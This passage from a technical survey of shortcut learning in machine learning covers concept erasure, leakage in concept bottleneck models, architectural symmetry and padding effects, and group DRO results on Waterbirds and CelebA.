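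After this edit, the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, so no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than one that ignores them, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss. Of the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear models. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for every image with a land background, and 1 or −1 with equal probability for every image with a water background. The average is 0 for both backgrounds, so LEACE leaves the neuron unchanged. A later layer can take the absolute value and identify the background perfectly. The guarantee is therefore most useful when only a linear layer follows the edit. Engineers can also remove directions while fine-tuning a language model, as a later section describes.

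Erasure can also produce the wrong model when the core and spurious features are correlated. When fitted to erase s in the running example, LEACE replaces s with 0 and x with x − 0.9s, the part of x that s does not predict. The best linear model then outputs x − 0.9s, which is uncorrelated with s in training but falls by 0.9 when s alone rises by one standard deviation. The model's mean squared error is 0.81, whereas deleting only s gives an error of zero. If the engineer fits LEACE to examples in which x and s are unrelated, it deletes s and leaves x intact.

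### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two stages, the concept predictor and the label predictor:

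- Independent training fits the concept predictor to human annotations of the concepts and the label predictor to the same annotations.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits the label predictor to its outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The knee task used ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The bird task used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species. In a third test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto their own type of background, such as forest paths, and reassigned the backgrounds for testing.

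| Model | Knee X-rays, root mean squared error | Birds, error rate | Birds with reassigned backgrounds, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck reduced the harm from the shortcut because many species share each attribute, so each attribute appears on many backgrounds. Suppose all 200 species are equally common and 100 of them have black wings. A forest path background has a correlation of 1 with the one species found there, but only 0.07 with black wings. The gradient signal for the background is therefore much weaker when the model learns attributes than when it learns species.

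But the concept predictor still receives the background. With enough capacity, it could memorise the 100 types of background that go with black wings. All three bottleneck models made at least twice as many errors on images with reassigned backgrounds as on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the kind of change, and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

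Bottlenecks can also protect against chance patterns. On the knee task, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard model trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear version of the problem with d inputs and k concepts. For large samples, the excess error of independent training, relative to that of standard training, is at most

(σ_Y² × k/d + σ_C²)/(σ_Y² + σ_C²)

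where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the label and σ_C² that of the noise in the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, this ratio is 0.1. The advantage disappears if the concept annotations are much noisier than the labels.

### Leaks through concept scores

Most concept bottlenecks pass on a continuous score for each concept instead of a yes or no. Scores of 0.90 and 0.99 for "bone spur" both mean that one is probably present, but the difference between them can carry other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* explains the problem using two properties of a representation.

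A representation is sufficient if it contains all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training a layer to predict a concept encourages sufficiency but not minimality. A 2025 paper argues that the layer is therefore not a true bottleneck.

Joint training rewards storing extra information in the concept scores. Suppose a concept is present in a group of images, and a hidden fact that holds in half of them would determine a label that is otherwise a 50–50 guess. If the model gives a score of 0.99 when the fact holds and 0.90 when it doesn't, the average concept loss is about 0.048 higher than if every score were 0.99, but the label loss can fall by as much as 0.69. The total loss therefore falls unless λ exceeds about 14, and Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the bird images. Raising λ discourages this leak but doesn't prevent it, because a smaller gap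 between the scores adds even less to the concept loss, and the label predictor can compensate with larger weights.

Under sequential training, the label's gradient never reaches the concept predictor. The concept scores can still leak other information by accident, for instance if blurred images from one hospital always receive less confident scores. Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning such cues. However, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes, the label predictor then learns from true concepts but has to use imperfect predictions of them after training, which tends to lower accuracy.

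The leaked information may be spurious, like the identity of a hospital, or it may be a core feature missing from the list of concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, so the model may encode hints of the spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the hidden information too.

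### Measurements of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a predicted concept ĉ reveals about the label y than the true concept c does. Their concepts-task leakage score for one concept is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y))/H(y)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than the true ones do. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over all concepts or pairs.

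High accuracy does not rule out a leak. On a simple dataset of numerical records, Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models with concept and label accuracies of at least 99 per cent. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy relative to a label predictor trained on true concepts, but the second lost 30 percentage points. On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, two models had concept accuracies that rounded to 1.000. When given the true concepts, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, but the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

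Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. When λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the label properly.

CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that two concepts reveal only together. A score introduced with the basketball example addresses this by comparing predictions from whole sets of learned concepts with predictions from the true ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure based on information theory. They found that leakage depended strongly on the numbers of features and concepts, but they tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

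*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied CTL and ICL to four architectures:

| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves more room for other information. The energy-based model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so label information can bypass them, and the model's low scores do not mean that its bottleneck is secure. The comparison used a single training run of each architecture, so small differences in scores may be due to chance.

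### Hard concepts and side channels

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Parisini and colleagues combined rounding with independent training and found that neither leakage score differed significantly from zero on any dataset they tried. But rounding does not correct the concept predictor, which may mistake a dark background for black wings and pass an incorrect 1 to the label predictor.

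Restricting the scores can reduce accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' joint model for birds, the label predictor received unbounded scores. When they limited the scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, the error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent, but correcting the concepts by hand became more effective. Independent training had an error of 24.0 per cent. On the knee task, sequential training matched joint training, so keeping the label's gradient away from the concepts did not increase the error.

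If the list of concepts is incomplete, an engineer can add a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the label predictor. This can restore accuracy but removes the restriction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such connections as a direct route for label information. Koh and colleagues suggest regularising the side channel, which again penalises the spurious pattern. Hong and colleagues tested such penalties and warn that spurious information can also persist in the concepts.

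A penalty can also replace the bottleneck. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, use a small set of annotated images to find directions in a hidden layer that correspond to medical concepts. They then penalise the angle between the network's activations and the space that these directions span. The penalty significantly improved robustness in an experiment on synthetic images, where squares had diagonal stripes in training but not in testing. To reduce leakage, one version of their method trains on the label, then on the concepts, and then on the label again with the lower layers frozen. The activations can still vary continuously within the concept space, so they can carry extra information just as concept scores can.

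### Whether shortcuts sit in one layer

If a network stored a shortcut in one layer, an engineer could restrict that layer and leave the rest unchanged. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localised in this way, using four types of image classifier, each divided into six blocks of layers. The shortcuts were a watermark on CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and the correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA.

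One study trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut, and made the two share some blocks. In one experiment, where the shortcut was a watermark, a single block learned only from clean images while the other five learned from watermarked ones. Training the most effective block this way removed 76 per cent of the extra error caused by the watermark in ConvNeXt-T, but no more than 49 per cent in DeiT-Ti. The figures for DeiT-Ti's six blocks add up to 151 per cent, so the blocks' contributions overlap.

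Which blocks mattered most also depended on the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov gave the networks more and more clean blocks, starting from the input. For the watermark in DeiT-Ti, most of the improvement came from the second and third blocks. For the gender shortcut, about 60 per cent of the improvement came from the fifth block in all four architectures.

Training only the last layer on clean images, and all earlier blocks on images with the shortcut, removed between 67 and 88 per cent of the extra error. The earlier blocks had therefore kept much of the information about the core features, but the original last layer did not use it well. Retraining the last layer requires images without the shortcut.

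Tsoy and Konstantinov also tried changing the learning rate or weight decay in selected blocks, and freezing all blocks but one. Their measurements helped predict where freezing or changing the learning rate would reduce the shortcut's effect, but not where changing weight decay would. They conclude that defences aimed at particular layers need to suit the dataset and architecture.

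## Restricting the form of the function: weight sharing, symmetry and monotonicity

An engineer can also keep all the inputs but restrict how the output depends on them, using weight sharing, symmetry constraints or monotonicity constraints. Each restriction blocks only the shortcuts that violate it. For example, weight sharing can block a shortcut based on an object's position, although many standard convolutional networks still let position affect the output. It does not block shortcuts based on colour, texture or background.

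### What a convolution removes

Suppose a layer turns a 32 by 32 greyscale image into a map of the same size. If every output can depend on every pixel, each of the 1,024 outputs needs 1,024 weights, or 1,048,576 in total. A convolution with one 3 by 3 filter needs nine. Locality limits each output to the 3 by 3 patch around its position, which leaves 9,216 weights, and weight sharing then makes all 1,024 positions use the same nine.

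Apart from effects at the borders, a convolution is equivariant to shifts, meaning that shifting the image shifts the output map by the same amount. For a function f, an input x and a transformation g, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, define the two main kinds of symmetry as follows:

equivariance: f(g·x) = g·f(x)

invariance: f(g·x) = f(x)

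In the first line, g may act differently on the output than on the input. For example, a filter that replaces each pixel with the sum of itself and its left-hand neighbour turns the row 0 1 0 0 0 into 0 1 1 0 0, and the shifted row 0 0 1 0 0 into 0 0 1 1 0. The output moves with the input, so the filter is equivariant. The largest value in the output is 1 in both cases. Global pooling, which takes the maximum or average over all positions, therefore turns the output of an equivariant map into an invariant number.

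Requiring invariance alone would restrict a linear model too much. If a weighted sum of pixels must stay the same under every shift, all the weights must be equal, and the model can respond only to total brightness. Convolutional networks avoid this by stacking equivariant layers with nonlinear steps between them and pooling only at the end.

### Positional shortcuts and the ones that remain

In the toy experiment with stars and moons, the network learned which corners the stars appeared in. A fully shift-invariant network could not learn this, because it cannot represent a position such as "top right". If s in the running example is the horizontal position of the object, such a network has no weight on s, so its reliance on s is zero in both the equal-scale and large-scale versions.

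Weight sharing does not prevent other shortcuts. It even makes a copyright watermark easier to learn, because one filter can detect the watermark wherever it appears and learns from every position at once. A network can also detect water by using a filter that measures blueness and averaging its output over the image.

Average pooling can also give a background a larger scale than the object. Suppose a boat fills 10 per cent of a picture and water fills the rest, and one filter outputs 1 on the boat while another outputs 1 on the water. After averaging, the boat feature is 0.1 and the water feature is 0.9, so the shortcut feature is nine times as large. Hermann and colleagues found a bias of this kind in ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. They drew a circle and a square at random positions in each image, with colours that indicated the label. When the two colours were equally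 predictive, the network relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew. When the circle's availability was four times that of the square, the network relied more on the circle even though its colour was less predictive.

### Fewer training examples

Weight sharing also protects against chance patterns, because a model with fewer free weights has fewer ways to fit accidents of the sample. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, measured the benefit in a simplified image task where each input consists of k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed signal whose sign, plus or minus, is the label. Everything else is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The table shows how the number of training examples needed grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

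| Network | Examples needed | Value for k = 16, d = 100, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least σ²k²d | 25,600 |
| Local, without sharing | between σ²kd and σ²k(k + d) | 1,600 to 1,856 |
| Convolutional | at most σ²(k + d) | 116 |

The fully connected network incurs one factor of k for locating the patches, which locality removes, and another for learning the signal separately in each patch, which weight sharing removes. The values are useful only for comparison, since the omitted constants could be large. The theorems also assume networks with one hidden layer, filters that line up exactly with the patches, and a training algorithm whose predictions do not change when all the data is rotated.

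The assumption about training is necessary. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting some weights to zero and others equal. We therefore cannot prove that the fully connected network needs more data from the size of its hypothesis class alone. But gradient descent from random Gaussian weights works equally well under any rotation of the input space, including rotations that mix the pixels together, so a fully connected network trained this way cannot take advantage of the pixels' arrangement.

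On one constructed task, a convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples, whatever the number of inputs d, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows at least as d². The label depends on whether the sum of squares is larger for the first half of the inputs or the second. Convolutional networks also did better in a version with CIFAR-10 photographs, where the label was whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second. If colour were a shortcut, the same advantage would help a convolutional network learn it from fewer examples.

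For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the benefit exactly. With n examples, d inputs and n > d + 1, enforcing a symmetry lowers the expected test error by

noise variance × (number of free weights removed)/(n − d − 1)

Suppose 20 inputs form ten mirrored pairs, the label does not change when the two members of every pair swap places, and the label noise has variance 1. The symmetry makes the weights in each pair equal, which removes ten free weights. With 100 examples, this lowers the error due to fitted noise from 0.25 to 0.13. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is only 0.001. These figures assume that the inputs are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and that the symmetry holds.

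Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, obtained a similar result for smooth functions. A finite set of symmetries multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the set, so if quarter turns leave the label unchanged, 1,000 examples are worth 4,000. A continuous symmetry can do more, because it removes a dimension from the problem. A function on a sphere that does not change under rotation about the vertical axis depends only on latitude. In their formula, the error falls in proportion to

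n^(−s/(s + d/2))

where s measures the smoothness of the function and d is now the number of dimensions. With s = 2, ten times as much data divides the error by 4.6 in two dimensions and by 6.3 in one.

Some of the benefit may come from weight sharing itself, whether or not it matches a symmetry. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, show that some non-equivariant forms of weight sharing have similar guarantees. They also show that locality helps generalisation but limits what the filters can express.

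None of these theorems measures protection against a positional shortcut. In the patch task, for example, the signal's position is random and unrelated to the label, so there is no such shortcut to exclude. The benefit the theorems describe also shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the benefit of excluding a positional shortcut.

### Monotonic and additive models

A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with all others fixed, never lowers the output. In a linear model, this means the input's weight is non-negative. In a neural network, it is enough that all weights are non-negative and no activation function (the nonlinear step each neuron applies to its total input) ever decreases.

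A monotonicity constraint can stop a model from learning a spurious pattern if the pattern runs in the direction the constraint forbids. For example, if patients with asthma receive more intensive care for pneumonia and therefore die of it less often, a model trained on their records would learn that asthma lowers the risk. This would be dangerous if doctors used the model to decide who needs care. If the engineer requires that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the model cannot learn this pattern directly, however strongly the training data support it. It may still learn the pattern from a proxy, such as an inhaler prescription, unless the engineer constrains that input too.

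A sign constraint does nothing against a shortcut whose weight has the permitted sign. In the running example with a noisy measurement of x, both unpenalised weights are positive, so requiring non-negative weights changes neither. Forbidding positive weights on s would set its weight to zero and raise the other weight from 0.275 to 0.667, but an engineer who knew enough to do this could delete s instead.

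If the inputs are uncorrelated, requiring non-negative weights removes about half of the chance patterns a model would otherwise fit. The fitted weight on an irrelevant input is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the constraint sets the negative weights to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

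An additive model excludes every interaction between inputs. The 1,000 blood measurements in the earlier example form 499,500 pairs, and the model cannot fit a chance pattern that depends on an interaction within any of those pairs. It can still fit chance patterns in single measurements and use a shortcut contained in one input, but the engineer can plot the curve for that input and remove the curve if it looks wrong.

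The restriction backfires if the core feature is itself an interaction. In the earlier XOR problem, neither of the two core inputs predicts the label alone. Suppose a third input, the shortcut, matches the label, which is −1 or 1, in 95 per cent of examples, and its errors are unrelated to the other two inputs. Under squared loss, the best additive model does not use the first two inputs and gives the third a weight of 0.9. A model that allowed interactions could fit the label exactly without the shortcut.

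### Position leaks through padding and downsampling

A filter centred on a pixel at the edge of an image needs values from beyond the edge. Most networks use zeros, which is called zero padding. As a 3 by 3 filter slides over the image, an interior pixel is then multiplied by all nine weights but a corner pixel by only four, so the layer no longer treats all positions alike.

A single filter can use this difference to detect position. In a row of five pixels, a filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour moves everything one place to the left. A bright pixel at the right-hand end moves to the fourth place, so the largest output is 1. A bright pixel at the left-hand end moves off the image, so the largest output is 0. Four such layers make a bright pixel in any of the first four places disappear, so a deep network can detect positions far from the edge.

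Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, demonstrated the leak with a one-layer network that had a single 5 by 5 filter and global max pooling. The network perfectly distinguished images with a patch at the top left from images with the same patch at the bottom right. Geirhos and colleagues' remark that a convolutional network could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons therefore holds only for networks without this leak.

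They then tested how far the effect reaches. They put small photographs in opposite corners of a black square and surrounded the square with black borders of increasing width. ResNet-18 could still classify the position with a border of 128 pixels, whereas no pixel in the usual 224 by 224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge. BagNet-33, in which each output depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, failed far from the border. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could detect position farther from the edge than networks with random filters, even though ImageNet training does not involve predicting position.

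Position is also easy to read from the hidden layers of ordinary networks. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two networks trained on ImageNet and trained a small convolutional layer without padding to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' activations. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and true positions.

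| Source of the prediction | Natural photographs | Plain white images |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 activations | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-152 activations | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A plain white image contains no information about position, so that information must come from the network, and the researchers traced it to zero padding. These correlations show that position information is available to later layers, but they do not measure how much the networks' classifications rely on it.

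Global pooling does not remove information about position. It discards the order of positions within each channel, the map that one filter produces, but keeps the channels separate. If one channel responds only near the left edge, its average still shows that something is there. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) identifies this channel-by-channel encoding as how position information survives pooling.

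Two findings on padding seem to conflict, probably because they describe different leaks of position information. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, report that networks without padding do not encode position. Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that convolution without padding is the most open to exploitation, because a corner pixel meets only one of the filter's nine weights. Without padding, a plain image produces the same activation everywhere, so nothing marks the border, but an object at the border still gets a weaker response than one in the middle.

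Kayhan and van Gemert recommend padding the image widely enough that every filter weight is applied to every pixel, and report that this helps most on small datasets. Wrapping the image so that its left edge borders its right also treats all pixels equally, but it makes neighbours of pixels that are far apart in the scene. Removing position information can also do harm, since some of it is useful, such as the fact that the sky is usually at the top of a photograph. Islam, Kowal and colleagues found that position information helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

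Downsampling also breaks shift invariance. Many networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only every second value. If a layer keeps the first, third and fifth values of the row 0 1 0 0 0 0, the result is 0 0 0. Shifting the row right by one pixel gives 0 0 1 0 0 0, and the result becomes 0 1 0. After five such steps, a network is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

The underlying problem is aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern. Keeping every second value of the stripes 0 1 0 1 0 1 gives either uniform black or uniform white, depending on where the sampling starts. Averaging neighbouring pixels first gives grey in both cases, but it also blurs fine core features such as a hairline fracture. Aliasing is probably a less dangerous source of shortcuts than padding, because it reveals whether an object sits on an odd or even pixel, which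 rarely correlates with the label, whereas padding can reveal which side of the image the object is on.

### Wrong symmetries and soft symmetry

A model with the wrong symmetry makes errors that more data cannot correct. If a digit classifier is invariant to 180-degree rotation, it must give the same label to a 6 and an upside-down 6, which looks like a 9. If all ten digits are equally common and every 9 is an upside-down 6, the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent.

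Soft symmetry is a compromise for when the engineer is unsure whether the symmetry holds. Any function can be split into an invariant part, which is its average over all the transformations, and a remainder. Elesedy and Zaidi use this split in their proofs. A hard restriction sets the remainder to zero, whereas soft symmetry only penalises it, for example through a penalty on the weights of a second, unrestricted part of the network.

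To see the advantage, suppose the label is x + 0.5p, where p is the object's position, which has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with x. An invariant model has a mean squared error of 0.25 however many examples it receives. If we instead put an L2 penalty on the weight of p and set λ = 100/n, which corresponds to a fixed prior belief about that weight, the model recovers on average half the effect of position with 100 examples and 99 per cent with 10,000.

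The same flexibility lets a positional shortcut back in. Suppose that s in the running example is the position and that x is measured with noise. At λ = 100/n and 10,000 examples, reliance on s is about 0.64, almost the same as the 0.65 without any defence. A fixed λ limits reliance only while the scale of s is modest. Setting λ = 10 nearly removes the reliance in the equal-scale version, but reliance returns to 0.65 when s has a standard deviation of 50. Penalising the remainder's output instead of its weights would remove the effect of scale, but the model would still use s to some extent at any finite λ. The data provide the same kind of evidence for a positional shortcut as for a real effect of position, so a penalty that allows the model to learn the real effect also allows it to learn the shortcut.

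### Built-in symmetry at large scale

Researchers disagree about whether to build symmetry into a model when data and computing power are plentiful. A model can instead learn a symmetry from training data augmented with shifted or rotated copies of the examples. Equivariant architectures are also more complicated, and many researchers suspect that they are harder to scale up. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins, uses a non-equivariant architecture with augmentation. However, building in a symmetry shrinks the hypothesis class, so training has fewer functions to rule out, which might save computation even with unlimited data.

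*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on a simulated physics problem, predicting the motion of colliding rigid objects. The laws governing this motion do not change when the scene is rotated, reflected or translated, provided that the direction of gravity turns with it. One model was a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and the other was a transformer with these symmetries built in.

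With a fixed computing budget and few distinct examples, the equivariant model did much better. Augmentation closed the gap when the standard model passed through the data thousands of times, but made no difference in a single pass. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model's loss was about half the standard model's at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Brehmer and colleagues fitted these curves to the lowest achievable loss, where C is the number of operations:

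standard: 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

According to the first curve, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. That is a large advantage for the equivariant model, but the operation count is idealised. Models with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the advantage.

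The fitted exponents also imply that the standard model improves slightly faster as compute budgets grow. If the fits are extrapolated, the curves cross at around 10²⁷ operations. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves may never cross, and the largest budget tested was a millionth of the compute used for the largest language models in 2024. Brehmer and colleagues say that their results, from one problem and two architectures, cannot settle the question.

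The dispute over augmentation and built-in symmetry is mostly about accuracy on data from the same source as the training set. Augmentation can also defend against a positional shortcut, because random shifts remove the correlation between position and label, leaving no gradient signal from position alone. Both methods require the engineer to know which transformations should leave the answer unchanged. Unlike augmentation, an equivariant architecture guarantees that the trained model respects the symmetry on new inputs, provided no part of the network breaks it.

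### How architecture changes the preference for easy features

An architecture can favour some features over others without excluding any. Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks on a core feature that predicted the label 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was 64 times as large but predicted the label 85 per cent of the time. Deeper networks relied more on the shortcut.

They also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations, so that a higher μ means a more predictive feature. A linear network has no bias towards the larger feature. A network with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. Predictivities of 90 and 85 per cent correspond to μ = 1.28 and 1.04, so the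 ReLU network favours the less predictive feature once its scale is about 1.24 times the other's. The proof approximates the ReLU network's behaviour with a quadratic and assumes little variation within each class. It shows which feature the network prefers, but not that the preference is strong.

Their tests on photographs are consistent with this account. A ResNet-18 trained on versions of Waterbirds relied on the background more than the statistically optimal classifier would. When the researchers enlarged the birds or removed patches or colour from the background, the network correctly classified more birds on misleading backgrounds.

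Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the simplicity bias of networks by changing only the activation function. They represented this function as about 50 points joined by straight lines and learned the heights of the points in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function fixed. The outer loop then adjusted the heights to lower the trained network's validation loss.

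To test for shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image. Both halves indicated the label in training, but only one did in each test set. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10 per cent) when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for photographs shifted the same architecture towards the photograph, and one learned for digits shifted it towards the digit. They conclude that the preference for simple features depends on the architecture and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent.

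The learned function did not remove the shortcut, because the network could still represent it. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative. With enough training, the network came to rely mainly on the digit again, so this defence also needed early stopping and validation images in which the digit was uninformative.

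## Tests on image classifiers: random labels and shortcuts

Large image classifiers can memorise completely random labels, even with ordinary regularisation. Memorising does little harm to average accuracy, but a network can keep a shortcut by memorising the few training images that contradict it instead of learning the core feature. In the best-known tests, stronger regularisation helped with this problem only when training also gave extra weight to those images.

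### Random labels

In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label, which left only chance patterns to learn. An Inception convolutional network reproduced all of the random labels, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer reproduced more than 99 per cent. On new images, both were right about 10 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing among ten classes.

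Ordinary regularisation made little difference. The Inception network still fitted 100 per cent of the random labels with weight decay and about 99 per cent with augmentation. Weight decay did stop a version of AlexNet, another convolutional network, from fitting them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted about 95 per cent of the random labels without regularisation and 91 per cent with dropout and weight decay. With the true CIFAR-10 labels, augmentation and weight decay together raised accuracy on new images only from about 86 to 89 per cent.

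The experiment shows that these networks can fit arbitrary labels, and that regularisation at its usual strength rarely prevents this. Networks may treat true labels differently, since true labels also offer patterns that many images share. The experiment also leaves open whether a much stronger penalty would prevent memorisation. In the Waterbirds tests described below, a network trained with a penalty 10,000 times the usual strength failed to fit some training images.

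Also in 2017, Arpit and colleagues compared how networks learn real and random data. On real images, the networks first learned simple patterns that many images share and memorised individual images later. Well-tuned dropout sharply reduced the fraction of random labels that a network fitted, but hardly changed its accuracy on real data. This is probably because many images reinforce a shared pattern under many different dropout masks, whereas the fit to a single image has to work under a new random mask each time training returns to that image.

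In benign overfitting, a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well. Benign overfitting and double descent changed how statisticians think about fitting noise, which they used to regard as dangerous in itself. Smaller models had seemed safer because they cannot do it. In the earlier example, where each image has a unique detail of size 10, a model with a weight of 1 on x can fit one mislabelled image by putting a weight of size 0.2 on that image's detail. New images lack the detail, so their predictions stay the same. Fitting noise does more harm when a model has barely enough weights to fit the training data and must distort the features that images share. Making the model larger can then lower the error on new data.

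### Waterbirds and CelebA

Benign overfitting concerns average accuracy, which can stay high while a model fails on a small group. Sagawa and colleagues studied such failures on Waterbirds, where they had created the correlation between bird and background, and on CelebA, where gender was already correlated with hair colour in the original photographs. They also fine-tuned a language model on MultiNLI. The smallest of its six groups, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, contains sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other despite a negation word.

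On each dataset, they compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest group loss. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for new inputs. Minimising the highest group loss protects against any change in the mix of groups, because the average loss on any mix cannot exceed the loss on its worst group.

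The L2 penalty for these image networks usually has a coefficient of 0.0001, but the strong penalties had coefficients of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after a small, fixed number of passes through the training data. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
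|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

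Stronger regularisation greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on both image datasets under ordinary training. Under group DRO, it raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 47 percentage points, although a strong L2 penalty did not raise it for the language model on MultiNLI.

### Why regularisation needed group weights

A strongly regularised network cannot fit every training image. Ordinary training counts every image equally, so misclassifying the few waterbirds on land raises the loss least. With the strong L2 penalty, the ordinary Waterbirds network correctly classified 35.7 per cent of the training images in its worst group, or 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. With early stopping, the figure was 7.1 per cent, or 4 of the 56. Group DRO cannot lower its loss by misclassifying one group to fit the others. With the same strong penalty, it correctly classified at least 97.5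 per cent of the training images in every group. The penalty also limited the drop in accuracy on new images, where worst-group accuracy was 84.6 per cent.

With standard regularisation, the network can memorise the exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement in this case. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but their figures show a gain of 17 percentage points on Waterbirds.

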